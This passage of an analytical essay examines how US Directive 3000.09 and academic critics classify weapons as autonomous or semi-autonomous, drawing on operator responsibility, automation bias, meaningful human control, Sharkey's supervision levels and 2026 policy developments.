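This supports the moral buffer only when people have almost no choice. Participants who still had a real choice felt about as responsible as those with no restrictions. The drone over the road is hard to classify because its operator also sees a single proposal and can only accept or refuse it, but refusing has different consequences in the two settings. Participants rejected the only available action in just 22 of 700 decisions, and doing so left them no other way to save the drone. If the operator of the drone over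 the road refuses, the lorry drives on, which may be the right result.

Faas and colleagues also point out that their participants were not experts and that nothing real was at stake. The researchers restricted participants' choices but did not try to persuade them, so the experiment cannot show how much a recommendation to kill would influence a trained soldier.

### From controlling to monitoring

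Royakkers and van Est expect cubicle warriors to move from being "in the loop", where they give a robot its tasks, to being "on the loop", where they watch it work and intervene only if something goes wrong. Operators of some weapons, such as the robot designed by Arkin's group, are literally on the loop. But the weapon's design puts them in that role, however alert and independent-minded they are.

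If the drone over the road requires approval for each attack, its operator stays in the loop, however bored or trusting they become. Describing the operator as "on the loop" because approval has become a habit is figurative, and it obscures whether the weapon holds fire or attacks when nobody acts.

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2013) argues in *The Future of Military Virtue* that people acquire moral skill through practice, much as they acquire a craft. Soldiers who rarely have to judge for themselves whether to use force may lose the ability to do it well, and Vallor thinks keeping a human on the loop to monitor the weapon would not remove this risk. An operator might then have the authority and time to refuse a nomination but no longer be able to recognise a bad one. The decision would become enforced more slowly than in Royakkers and van Est's account, but Vallor's explanation is perhaps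 more convincing. Vallor accepts that whether a given technology has this effect is an empirical question.

### What the student survey measured

The fourth premise rests on locus of control, a psychological term for how much control people believe they have over outcomes. Royakkers and van Est write that people who believe they have little control, such as those in monitoring roles, are particularly likely to go along with unethical decisions. Their source is *Moral disengagement in ethical decision making* (Detert, Treviño and Sweitzer, 2008).

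That study used three waves of survey data from 307 undergraduates in business and education to examine how six differences between individuals affect moral disengagement. These include empathy, cynicism and moral identity, which is roughly how much being a moral person matters to someone's sense of self.

A survey of this kind can help show which people are prone to moral disengagement, but Royakkers and van Est's argument depends on the claim that a monitoring job makes people more prone to it. A student who generally sees life as outside their control differs from a confident officer who has been told to watch a screen. To test the premise, researchers would have to assign similar people either to control or to monitor the same system, then compare how often each group went along with a harmful order.

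The measurements are also open to question. *Why employees do bad things* (Moore, Detert, Treviño and colleagues, 2012) introduced a new measure of people's tendency to disengage morally. To explain why the field needed one, the paper listed the 2008 study among those that had each used a new measure, often without developing it systematically.

The premise that people who feel powerless resist less is still quite plausible. But the cited study is only weak evidence that it holds for soldiers, and it doesn't estimate how often an operator would give in.

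### Abstract images and speed

Drone operators have reported fatigue and strain from what they see on screen and from moving between combat and home life. One described fighting for 12 hours, then driving home and within 20 minutes talking to the children about their homework. Some people have suggested reducing the stress by replacing realistic images with abstract ones. Royakkers and van Est object that this would make it harder for operators to grasp that they are killing people. At the extreme, an army could let operators believe they were playing a computer game.

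An operator deceived in that way would not know what they were deciding, and most of the blame would belong to whoever deceived them. But the systems the two authors describe are very different, because they show real video. The two authors quote one pilot who compared the work to a video game, and they also report that operators find it distressing. Both may be true of different people, or of the same person on different days. The reports of distress mean that distance and screens alone do not reliably numb operators.

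Speed is a more serious problem. A robot can combine information from many sources faster than a person can, and the operator then gets what Royakkers and van Est call an overly "clean" picture. That picture leaves out which reports the software combined, which it discarded, and how reliable they were. Royakkers and van Est cite research by Ham and van den Bos, who found that people judge less accurately when they have to respond at once to information obtained indirectly. That research was about judgements of social justice, but the operator of the drone over the road faces a similar difficulty. Royakkers and van Est also cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, as a sign that automation can hurry people into decisions.

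An operator who has a few seconds and is shown a single marked lorry cannot check the software's recommendation. They can still refuse it, and could routinely refuse any recommendation they can't check. Whether that is realistic depends largely on their superiors. If commanders expect operators to approve targets within seconds and reprimand those who hesitate, operators will approve almost everything, and most of the pressure to do so will come from the organisation rather than the software.

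Speed and missing information are therefore stronger reasons than ethical governors to think that an operator's decision is enforced. A weapon without any moral rules in its software can still leave its operator too little time and information to decide differently. The claim that governors blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons is weak as a claim about governors in general, but much stronger when applied to fast systems whose operators see only what the software has selected.

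### Whether operators can be responsible

Royakkers and van Est take their account of responsibility from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this account, people are responsible for a decision only if they had control over their behaviour and its consequences, meaning that they acted freely and knew what they were doing. Someone who acted under coercion is therefore not responsible, nor is someone who did not know the relevant facts, unless they could reasonably have been expected to know them.

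The 2010 paper argues that cubicle warriors fail both conditions, lacking control because the robot steers them and knowledge because the screen hides what is happening to real people. In 2015 its authors concluded only that holding operators responsible would be more difficult.

This matters because, according to Robert Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), a just war requires that someone can be held responsible for each death. Sparrow thinks we owe this even to our enemies, and that killing them without anyone accepting responsibility is treating them like vermin. Their families are entitled to know who killed them and why. The requirement is also practical, because courts cannot prosecute war crimes if nobody is responsible for them.

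Sparrow believes that autonomous weapons with advanced artificial intelligence would fail this demand, and that requiring an operator to approve each attack would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. Royakkers and van Est in effect reply that it might not, because if the operator is present but not responsible, the responsibility gap that Sparrow fears also arises in weapons with a human in the loop.

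They are not convinced that Sparrow's demand is correct, noting that we do not usually judge whether an act is permissible by whether someone can be held responsible for it afterwards. Even so, they think it matters that somebody answers for civilian deaths, because victims want it and because armies otherwise have less reason to learn from mistakes.

### Replies about responsibility

One reply is that other people remain answerable even if the operator is not. Royakkers and Olsthoorn place the main responsibility on commanders, who decide whether to deploy a robot and must take all reasonable measures to prevent war crimes. They think this typically holds even for autonomous robots, though a commander might have an excuse if a robot did something unforeseeable. For such cases, they cite a proposal by Champagne and Tonkens that a sufficiently senior officer accept responsibility in advance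 for whatever the robot does, and that the army not use the robot if nobody is willing to.

Designers can also be responsible under the law of negligence if they failed to take reasonable care. In October 2007 a malfunctioning robotic gun in South Africa killed nine soldiers, and moral reflection by an operator would not have saved them. Royakkers and Olsthoorn admit that in military practice designers are rarely held responsible for poor design. When many people share responsibility, each can also blame the others.

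This reply meets Sparrow's demand without showing that operators are responsible. The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus defends the stronger claim that operators can be negligent. He argues that even operators who lack moral awareness still have a duty to take adequate steps to find out the relevant facts, including the risks of relying on automation.

Leveringhaus's point follows from the knowledge condition, which includes what people ought to have known. A driver who hits a cyclist because of a dirty windscreen did not see the cyclist, but should have cleaned the windscreen. Likewise, an operator who knows that the drone often mistakes farm vehicles for military ones, and approves every nomination anyway, is at fault for those approvals. The case against the operator is weaker if the army trained them to trust the software or never told them about the errors. An operator who is punished for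 refusing also has a partial excuse, though soldiers have a duty to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

Another reply is that the law assigns duties to people regardless of how they feel about their role. A 2026 article in The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, describes a commander who receives a target recommendation from an ally's AI model at 2.47 am, with a reported confidence of 0.94. The commander cannot fully audit the recommendation and has 90 seconds to authorise the strike, including 30 for the legal officer. The laws of war still apply, including the test of what a reasonable commander would have done. The article also cites Articles 86 and 87 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, which cover commanders' responsibility, and reminds readers that they can say no.

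The Cove leaves the matter open because published Australian doctrine does not yet specify what standard applies to such a commander. It suggests that the legal officer ask whether evidence independent of the AI shows that the target is lawful. If there is no such evidence, or no time to examine it, the honest answer would often be to refuse.

But the law can give someone a duty that their equipment makes almost impossible to perform. Faas and colleagues warn that such people may become scapegoats. A fair system would place more responsibility on those who set the time limit and chose the software than on the operator who had 90 seconds to decide. But the difficulty of the duty does not show that the operator has no responsibility.

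A practical objection to excusing operators altogether is that it could make them more likely to merely follow the machine, which is the reason given for excusing them. Cummings cites a flight simulation experiment in which people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors from trusting the automation. If that carries over to weapons, telling operators that they are not responsible would make them check less.

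### Blame and classification are separate

If the operator is not responsible for an attack, it does not follow that the weapon decided to carry it out, and even if the weapon did decide, someone may still be responsible.

Suppose an operator is flying a drone with an ordinary camera and no targeting software. A commander falsely says that a lorry on the road is full of enemy fighters and orders an attack. The operator has good reason to believe this and fires. They may well be blameless, because they could not have been expected to know the truth. But no machine selected the lorry, so the drone would not count as autonomous.

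Suppose an officer launches a munition that searches an area by itself and attacks any vehicle matching its target library. The officer knows the munition cannot distinguish military lorries from farm lorries, but sends it over a market town anyway. Although the munition is autonomous under the US definitions, the officer is responsible for the farmers it kills.

So a weapon may still be semi-autonomous even if its operator, under extreme pressure, is not to blame. And someone may still have to answer for what a weapon does if it is autonomous in practice. Royakkers's later chapter with Olsthoorn accepts this second possibility. It repeats that governors could blur the line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, but holds commanders answerable for both.

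Part of the confusion comes from the word "autonomous". Sparrow uses it for an agent that acts on ends it has in some way chosen, and argues that nobody else can be responsible for what such an agent does. Autonomy in this strong sense does go with a lack of human responsibility. But Sparrow also writes that weapons that only pursue a target after launch, which people sometimes call autonomous, raise no new ethical questions. The US definition is weaker than Sparrow's, and the munition over the market town meets it without having any ends of its own.

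## Classifying a weapon by what it is designed to do

US Directive 3000.09 defines a semi-autonomous weapon by what it is "intended" to do, so the category depends on the role the operator is supposed to have, not on how carefully the operator thinks before approving an attack. The weapon remains semi-autonomous even if the operator approves every nominated target without looking, just as a car with cruise control does not become self-driving when the driver looks at a phone.

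The directive does not explain this choice, but its procedures suggest a good reason for it. The Department of Defense requires officials to document why a weapon needs no senior approval, ideally once before formal development and again before fielding. Before development, the weapon may be little more than a design, and nobody has operated it in combat. Officials cannot know how attentive its operators will be, but they can check whether the design allows it to attack without an operator's approval.

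An operator's attention also varies from hour to hour. The operator of the drone over the road may study the first lorry of a shift closely and approve the tenth without looking. If the category depended on attention, the drone could be semi-autonomous in the morning and autonomous by the evening, and no official could say in advance which rules applied to it. Commanders would find such a rule hard to follow because, although they can make sure that nobody switches off the approval step, they cannot easily tell whether the operator is thinking before approving a strike.

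On this view, over-reliance on the software is a defect for engineers and trainers to fix. The directive's glossary lists "human error" and "faulty human-machine interaction" among the causes of failure. The armed services must design weapons in both categories to make failures less likely and less harmful. The interface must show which actions the operator must perform and which the system will perform. The services must also test the weapon under realistic conditions and certify that its operators have the training to exercise appropriate judgement.

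This is a convincing reason to leave attention out of the definition, but it does not justify ignoring attention in testing. Before fielding the drone, a service could put trained operators in a simulator, mix false nominations with correct ones, and count how many false ones they approve. The directive's general requirement for realistic testing would allow such an experiment, but the directive sets no maximum error rate for operators.

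### What the category decides

The directive bans neither autonomous nor semi-autonomous weapons. A weapon's category mainly helps determine whether three senior officials have to approve it before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second.

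These officials must verify, among other things, that the weapon allows appropriate human judgement, operates within the time and area its commander intended, and accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for an urgent military need.

| Weapon | US category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| The drone over the road, if it needs approval for every attack and has no other mode | Semi-autonomous | No |
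| The same drone with an added mode in which it attacks lorries unless the operator stops it | Both, depending on the mode | Yes |
| Phalanx, when it defends a crewed ship against missiles | Operator-supervised autonomous | No |
| A munition that searches an area for lorries and attacks them by itself | Autonomous | Yes |

Phalanx is exempt from the review because of its purpose. The directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that protect bases, crewed ships or vehicles from sudden or massed attacks, if they select only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment rather than people. A similar gun that targeted approaching soldiers would need the review.

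The services still have to test semi-autonomous weapons and review their legality, so the physicist Mark Gubrud overstated the effect of their exemption when he described it in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists as a green light for immediate development (Gubrud, 2015). The larger difference between autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons is in who checks the interface and training. Before an autonomous weapon is fielded, senior officials outside the service must confirm that these have been shown to support human judgement. For a semi-autonomous weapon, that job falls largely to the service that wants to use it, although the Pentagon's test office oversees some programmes.

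This arrangement is questionable when a machine nominates the targets. The operator of the drone over the road is supposed to catch the software's mistakes, so it is very important that the interface makes this possible, yet the senior officials never have to examine the interface.

*The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026) describes an October report by a congressional watchdog. Officials acknowledged that AI projects, including weapons, do not always adhere closely to the department's own AI guidelines. This finding concerns AI projects in general and provides little evidence about how operators treat nominations. But the directive relies on the department's AI principles as a safeguard for weapons in both categories, so the finding weakens the assurance that design and training will deal with over-reliance.

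Outsiders can't judge how well the senior review works, either, because no public record shows whether it has stopped dangerous weapons or led to changes in their design. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS before the 2023 revision, called the process "incredibly rigorous". However, Human Rights Watch cites a 2019 congressional report stating that no weapon was known to have gone through it. When campaigners asked in January 2023 whether any had, a Pentagon official declined to comment on individual weapons. DefenseScoop (2023) also got no answer that October.

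### The belief that the directive requires a human in the loop

When the first directive appeared in 2012, many readers took the senior review for a moratorium. Wired promised in a headline, which Gubrud quotes, that a human would "always decide when a robot kills you". The Pentagon denied there was a moratorium. CSIS pointed out that the directive neither banned autonomous weapons nor required a human in the loop, and that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in it. The 2023 text does not contain the phrase either.

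The Pentagon has since encouraged the same misunderstanding. In June 2026 an official told the Washington news outlet NOTUS that, according to the directive, a person had "always been in the loop" whenever the military used autonomous functions (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

This description of the directive is wrong if "in the loop" has its usual meaning, because the directive sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons, which need no further action from an operator once activated. In January 2023 the Department of Defense described the policy more accurately, as requiring senior officials to review autonomous weapons that do not qualify for an exemption.

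The official may have meant only that a person always activates the weapon and is responsible for its use. The rest of the statement supports this reading, because it places responsibility for the lawful use of AI on the operator and the chain of command. But under this reading, a sailor who switches on Phalanx and then leaves the room is also in the loop.

The official may also have been describing current practice. Noah Tan, writing in Just Security in July 2026, thought it natural to read the policy as meaning that the US military does not currently authorise the deployment of offensive, fully autonomous weapons. Tan knew of no reports to the contrary, but also knew of no direct statement from the Pentagon that it isn't deploying them.

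The difference between practice and policy matters because practice can change without a new directive. If the three officials approved a weapon that selects and attacks lorries by itself, the military could field it under the existing directive.

### Who counts as the operator

Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, made a more basic objection in *Autonomous or "Semi" Autonomous Weapons?* (Duck of Minerva, 2015), calling the two categories "a distinction without difference". She divided a weapon's functions into mobility, navigation, targeting and triggering. People tend to call a weapon semi-autonomous if it performs only some of these. But certain "fire and forget" weapons perform nearly all of them and are still called semi-autonomous, because at some point a person chose what they should look for, such as the infrared image of a particular tank.

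Roff then imagined a future weapon that learns to recognise targets from training data. Because a person chose the data, an army could say that a human operator had selected the targets. The 2012 directive did not define "operator", which could have meant the programmer who assembled the data, the commander who ordered the attack or the airman who pressed the button. An army could therefore label almost any weapon semi-autonomous by choosing whom to count as the operator.

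The 2023 text answers most of this objection. It defines an operator as "a person who operates a platform or weapon system", which hardly describes a programmer who collected pictures of tanks years earlier. It also excludes general classes of target from what counts as a specific target group, so choosing those pictures would not count as selecting one.

Roff counted Harpy as semi-autonomous because a person had decided beforehand that it should attack hostile radars. Under the 2023 wording, "hostile radars" is a class of target, so an American weapon sent to patrol for any radar it could find would be autonomous and would need senior review.

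Roff also worried that a tank or a radar is not always a lawful target. Its location, its use and the military advantage of destroying it all matter. The directive addresses this with legal reviews and the laws of war, which apply to weapons in both categories, so classifying a weapon as semi-autonomous is not evidence that a particular attack is lawful.

The airman who presses a button on command is a harder case than the programmer. The airman is plainly the operator, but may have played no part in choosing the target beyond following an order. The definition of an operator does not specify how much the person must contribute.

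### When the operator only says "go"

Gubrud asked whether selecting a target consists of a commander's decision, an operator's commands to the weapon, or the system reporting that it has detected some targets and receiving a "Go" from a person. The 2012 directive defined selection as a "determination" but did not specify which of these counted.

One of Gubrud's examples was the Long-Range Anti-Ship Missile, which Lockheed Martin was developing for the US military. In a promotional video, the missile avoids unexpected threats, searches for an enemy fleet, identifies the one ship it will attack and plans its approach without contact with a human decision-maker. In 2013 Gubrud asked officials of the Pentagon's advanced research agency whether the missile was autonomous, but they didn't answer. The New York Times reporter John Markoff later confirmed that the Pentagon classed it as semi-autonomous.

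Paul Scharre, a principal author of the 2012 directive, and the political scientist Michael Horowitz replied that the important decision is the human's. They would define a semi-autonomous weapon as one intended to engage only targets that "a human has decided are to be engaged", and would avoid using the word "decision" for anything the weapon does. Gubrud answered that the missile does make decisions. When it approaches an unknown ship, it compares radar and infrared signals with its database, calculates how well they match, and attacks if the score is above a threshold. The threshold has to be set below complete certainty, or the missile would never hit anything, so it could mistake a cruise liner for its target and kill the passengers.

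The disagreement is partly about words. If an officer chose a particular cruiser and the missile hits a liner, the officer selected the right target and the missile misidentified it. The directive calls this an "unintended engagement" and treats it as something that testing should make less likely. That seems reasonable as long as the officer chose one ship. If the description would fit several ships in the area and the missile picks one, the missile has done at least part of the selection. The 2023 text allows for this only if the ships belong to a specific group, such as a particular flotilla.

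When the machine nominates the target, the drone's software finds the lorry and then a person says "go". Scharre and Horowitz's wording would make this semi-autonomous, because a human has decided that the drone should attack. The current directive probably would too, because the operator keeps the final decision. On this reading, "go" counts as selection if the drone would not have attacked without it.

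Gubrud called such weapons "nearly autonomous" and worried that engineers could readily modify a weapon that needs only a "go" from a person so that it no longer needs one. The directive requires senior review before anyone turns a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one, unless an exemption applies, and it bars commanders from making or using such a modification without that approval. But these rules do not make the change technically harder. An army with thousands of nearly autonomous drones could convert them with a software update, and in a war it might well obtain the urgent waiver. This is a serious problem for a treaty that relies on the categories, because other countries could not count on the approval step remaining in place.

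Gubrud also thought that human control is not meaningful if operators merely approve what the machine decides. But Gubrud's definition of autonomy does not depend on the operator's state of mind. Under that definition, a weapon is autonomous once it can complete an engagement without further human intervention. An inspector could check this before the weapon is fielded, as with the Pentagon's test. The two tests classify the anti-ship missile differently, and Gubrud would call it autonomous. Neither test classifies the drone as autonomous while it is waiting for approval.

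Scharre and Horowitz objected that Gubrud's definition would also cover the Wren, a German Second World War torpedo that homed in on the noise of a ship's propeller. If autonomous weapons are that old, they argued, the debate is "a lot of fuss for nothing". Gubrud replied that a treaty could list older kinds of weapon and exempt them from a ban.

Gubrud proposed requiring an accountable operator of a nearly autonomous weapon to act deliberately at each decision to proceed, and requiring an encrypted record of the decision and the data behind it. The Pentagon could adopt these requirements without changing its categories. The record would show investigators whether the drone's operator had seen anything besides the software's mark on the lorry, and how long they took to approve.

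### Weapons that could do more than their users allow

Tan objects to the claim that officials can check a weapon's category in advance. Some weapons can operate autonomously, but armies field them as semi-autonomous only because of doctrine and policy. The Altius drone, whose operator makes the final decision to attack, is reportedly one of these. An engineer who took an Altius apart might find everything an autonomous weapon needs.

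STM, which makes the Turkish Kargu-2 drone, says a human operator is meant to perform every part of its precision strikes. But a 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data link to the operator, which led some analysts to conclude that it had been fully autonomous. STM disputes this. If the analysts are right, the drone's users did not give the operator the role STM described.

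A defender of the US approach can reply that the directive was written with such weapons in mind. It requires senior review for weapons with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes, and it requires commanders to use every weapon as approved. So if the Pentagon bought a drone intending to use both modes offensively, it could not avoid the review by promising to use mainly the semi-autonomous one.

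The directive is harder to apply to a drone with an autonomous mode that the Pentagon does not intend to use. It exempts from the review semi-autonomous weapons "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. On the more natural reading, the drone needs no review as long as the officials who buy it plan to leave the mode off. The wording emphasizes intention, and the directive's flow chart also exempts a weapon "only intended to be used" as semi-autonomous. Read strictly, however, the exemption could exclude any weapon with a working autonomous mode.

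This undermines the best argument for the approach, because inspectors can check whether a drone has an autonomous mode but not whether anyone will want to use it in a future war. The Pentagon could restore much of the advantage by requiring a review whenever a weapon has such a mode, or by exempting a drone only if its maker has removed the mode. Either rule appears stricter than the present text, and the first would probably give reviewers many more weapons to assess.

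### The revision ordered in June 2026

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026 gave the defence secretary until 3 September to issue the new version of the directive. It also requires a yearly review to keep up with the capabilities of AI.

The memorandum does not define autonomous weapons or mention target recommendations. The update must "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and follow the memorandum's general policy that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. "Controllability" means being able to monitor a system and take corrective action. A supervisor on the loop could meet that standard without approving any attack beforehand, so the memorandum gives little reason to expect a new rule that someone must always be in the loop.

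As of early December 2026, three months after the deadline, there seems to be no public sign of the new directive and no report that the Pentagon has issued or delayed it. It is therefore unclear whether the definitions have changed or whether the update deals with machine nominations. The 2023 version appears to be the latest public text.

A new version of the directive would not necessarily change the line between the categories. The 2023 revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added the flow chart and a working group to advise on reviews, but experts told Breaking Defense that it imposed no major new limits. To settle which category the drone over the road belongs in, the next version would have to state whether accepting a nomination counts as selecting a target, and what the operator must be able to see and do for it to count. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further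 and proposes treating the targeting software as a weapon system in its own right.

Annual reviews would make it easier to correct the definitions. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, told NOTUS that AI policy can be out of date within six months. But weapons take years to develop, and if the definitions changed often, a drone could enter development as semi-autonomous and need senior review by the time it was ready to field. Horowitz, whom the Pentagon put in charge of the previous update in 2022, said the current version was designed to adapt to new technology.

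Meanwhile, the Pentagon is preparing to buy and use many more such weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 30 November memo about a new command that would bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. The Pentagon plans to propose a first permanent commander by 7 January and wants the command to begin operating by 1 October 2027.

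### Contractors and Congress

The categories also matter to the companies that supply the software. In February 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic had a dispute over several issues, including the use of Anthropic's model Claude in fully autonomous weapons. If a supplier ruled out only autonomous weapons as the Pentagon defines them, the Pentagon could still use its model to recommend targets for people to approve.

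NSPM-11 strengthens the government's position in such disputes. It directs agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they may grant waivers of up to a year. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) reads this as an order to drop AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum does not say this explicitly, but a company that tried to enforce limits by switching off its model would clearly risk losing its contracts.

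Some members of Congress want limits written into law. Ruben Gallego, a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June to ask what the Pentagon was considering for the new directive. He had received no answer when NOTUS published its article. Gallego feared that taking people out of the kill chain, which the existing directive already allows with senior approval, would make it easier to kill and to go to war.

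The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment". It would also bar the military from using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon, and require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons to Congress. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes a provision by Senator Mark Kelly to ensure that humans keep authority over lethal force. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that a Senate panel has approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.

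In June the bill had not reached the Senate floor, and its progress since then is unclear. The House and Senate usually negotiate a joint text late in the year, so they could still change or drop the provisions.

If the bill became law, its clause on planning could matter more for machine nominations than the directive does, because it covers the use of AI to plan attacks. That would seem to include headquarters software that may fall outside the directive. But the bill borrows the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without explaining it. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations described the phrase as deliberately flexible, because the right level depends on the weapon and its surroundings. The Pentagon could therefore argue that an operator who approves a nomination within ten seconds has exercised enough judgment, and a court or congressional committee would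 find little in the bill's text to contradict that.

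## Classifying a weapon by how much control people really have

Many critics of autonomous weapons think an approval given in ten seconds, with no independent view of the target, is a human decision in name only. They would judge a weapon by whether it is under meaningful human control, which means that people actually control the use of force, with enough information, time and power to refuse. Campaigners brought the phrase into the debate in 2013, and diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have since defined it in several ways.

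The standard can serve as a test for classifying weapons or as a requirement for all of them. As a test, it would classify the drone over the road as autonomous if its operator's approval is a formality. If the standard were a requirement instead, the drone would remain semi-autonomous, but an army would be forbidden to use it with approval that is only a formality. Supporters often want both, but each needs a different argument.

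### Sharkey's levels of supervision

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent campaigner against autonomous weapons, described five levels of human supervision in *Staying in the Loop* (2016). They adapt Sheridan's longer scale of automation to the choice of a target:

1. A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. Software provides a list of targets, and a person chooses which to attack.
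3. Software selects a target, and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects a target, and a person has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. Software selects a target and attacks it without human involvement.

Sharkey accepts level 1 if the operator knows the situation around the target at the time of the attack, notices changes, and has time to think about whether the attack is necessary and whom else it might harm. The operator also needs a quick way to call off the attack. Level 2 can be acceptable if the operator meets the same conditions and can reject every target on the list. Sharkey is wary of ranked lists because a hurried operator will tend to choose whatever is at the top.

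In Sharkey's view, control fails at level 3 because of automation bias: operators who see a single proposal tend to accept it and stop looking for evidence against it. Level 4 is worse because the attack goes ahead if the operator has doubts but does nothing, whereas the laws of war require soldiers to presume that a person of doubtful status is a civilian. At level 5, nobody supervises the attack.

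The drone over the road is at level 3, and so is Patriot when its operator has to press "Confirm". Sharkey rejects this arrangement, but the Pentagon treats it as ordinary semi-autonomous operation because US policy draws its line one level further down, between levels 3 and 4.

Level 3 of Sharkey's scale seems too broad to condemn as a whole. An operator who receives one nomination, a live video of the lorry and ten minutes to watch it has more control than an operator who must pick from twenty lorries in ten seconds, yet the single nomination ranks lower on the scale. Sharkey's conditions for level 1 are a better guide to control than the levels. If an operator at level 3 met all of them, the only remaining reason to reject the arrangement would be the prediction that people shown one option stop thinking, which experiments can test.

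### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to define meaningful human control more precisely in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They started from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of responsibility, which Royakkers and van Est also use, and extended it from a single person to a system of people, machines and institutions. Such a system is under meaningful human control if it meets two conditions.

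The first is tracking, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Suppose a commander wants to destroy lorries carrying ammunition and spare those carrying civilians. The drone and its operator, taken together, track the commander's reasons if they would attack a lorry carrying ammunition but not the same lorry carrying children. Either the software or the operator can be the one to detect the children.

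The second condition is tracing. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be able to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and must also understand that others can rightly hold them responsible for those effects. An army can fail this condition when the necessary knowledge is divided among several people. For example, the engineers may know that the software confuses farm lorries with military ones in dusty conditions, but not that the army is using it in a desert. The commander may know about the desert but not the flaw, and the operator may have been told only that the software is reliable.

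Neither condition requires a person to approve each attack. A crew that switches on Phalanx in open sea could satisfy both, because anything approaching there at missile speed is almost certainly a missile. A drone whose operator approves every recommendation could still fail both. The account therefore shows that a weapon's autonomy and people's control over it are different properties, and that an army can have too little control over a semi-autonomous weapon as well as an autonomous one. It gives little support to critics who want to relabel the drone as autonomous.

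The conditions are hard to apply because they set no threshold. A drone that spares civilians in nine cases out of ten tracks its commander's reasons better than one that spares them in five, but the theory doesn't specify how closely a weapon must track those reasons. It also leaves room for argument about whose reasons count when the designer, the commander and the operator want different things.

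### Which side of the line a habitual approver is on

*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) proposes a taxonomy for all AI systems that defines being "in" or "on" the loop by a person's causal role in the decision. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, change or override them. The paper compares the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

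Baum and Laux write that if a process needs a sign-off, "the endorsement is a gate, however routine", even when the person approves everything out of habit. The drone's operator is therefore in the loop even when half asleep, since no attack would happen without the button press. Like the US definitions, the taxonomy puts its main division between having to approve an attack and being able to veto it. Baum and Laux regard this as a difference in kind, though it is only one more step on Sheridan's scale.

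But they deny that being in the loop amounts to oversight. Their definition of a human overseer requires someone whom the organisation has systematically prepared to monitor the system and who can intervene and substantially reduce its risks. A person who clicks "approve" without judging anything does not qualify. A well-prepared supervisor with a veto over an autonomous weapon may protect people better than a careless approver of a semi-autonomous one.

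The classification also depends on which process one is describing. The operator must approve every attack, but the software nominates targets on its own. It marks some lorries and ignores others, and the operator may never learn about those it ignored. Critics who feel that the machine has "really" decided are arguably thinking of this earlier nomination process.

Baum and Laux draw another distinction that is more relevant to the drone. Sometimes people could in principle reach the same judgement without the system, and sometimes their judgement depends on how the system represents the world, as when a surgeon operates through an augmented-reality display. An operator with ordinary video of the lorry is in the first position. An operator who sees only a red symbol on a map is closer to the second, and has nothing to check the symbol against. Baum and Laux argue that oversight requires people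 to be able to make assessments at least partly independently of the system.

The taxonomy also explains why it is awkward to make one person both approve attacks and guard against the software's mistakes. The operator is part of the process they are supposed to watch from outside. Baum and Laux suggest having someone else look for patterns across many decisions, or having the system show when the operator's judgement differs from an independent benchmark. An army could adopt either without changing how it classifies the drone.

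European law offers a precedent for treating a recommendation as the decision. The EU's data protection regulation restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing". In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which Baum and Laux cite, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on the score. Applied to weapons, that reasoning would make the machine's target nomination the decision whenever operators rely heavily on it. The regulation does not govern warfare, but the case shows that a court can look past a formal human approval.

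### What the Red Cross and SIPRI propose

In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2020), SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three kinds of practical measures for human control. The first limits the weapon itself, such as which targets it may attack and for how long. The second limits its surroundings, such as by keeping it away from civilians. The third sets requirements for how people supervise it. The first two protect people even if the operator is inattentive. For example, an operator who approves attacks carelessly does less harm if a drone can attack only along ten miles of desert road that civilians do not use.

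The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes two stricter rules for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The first would ban those that target people. The second would restrict the rest to targeting objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars. This would exclude objects whose military use can end, such as a bus that carries soldiers in the morning but may be back in civilian use by the time of the strike.

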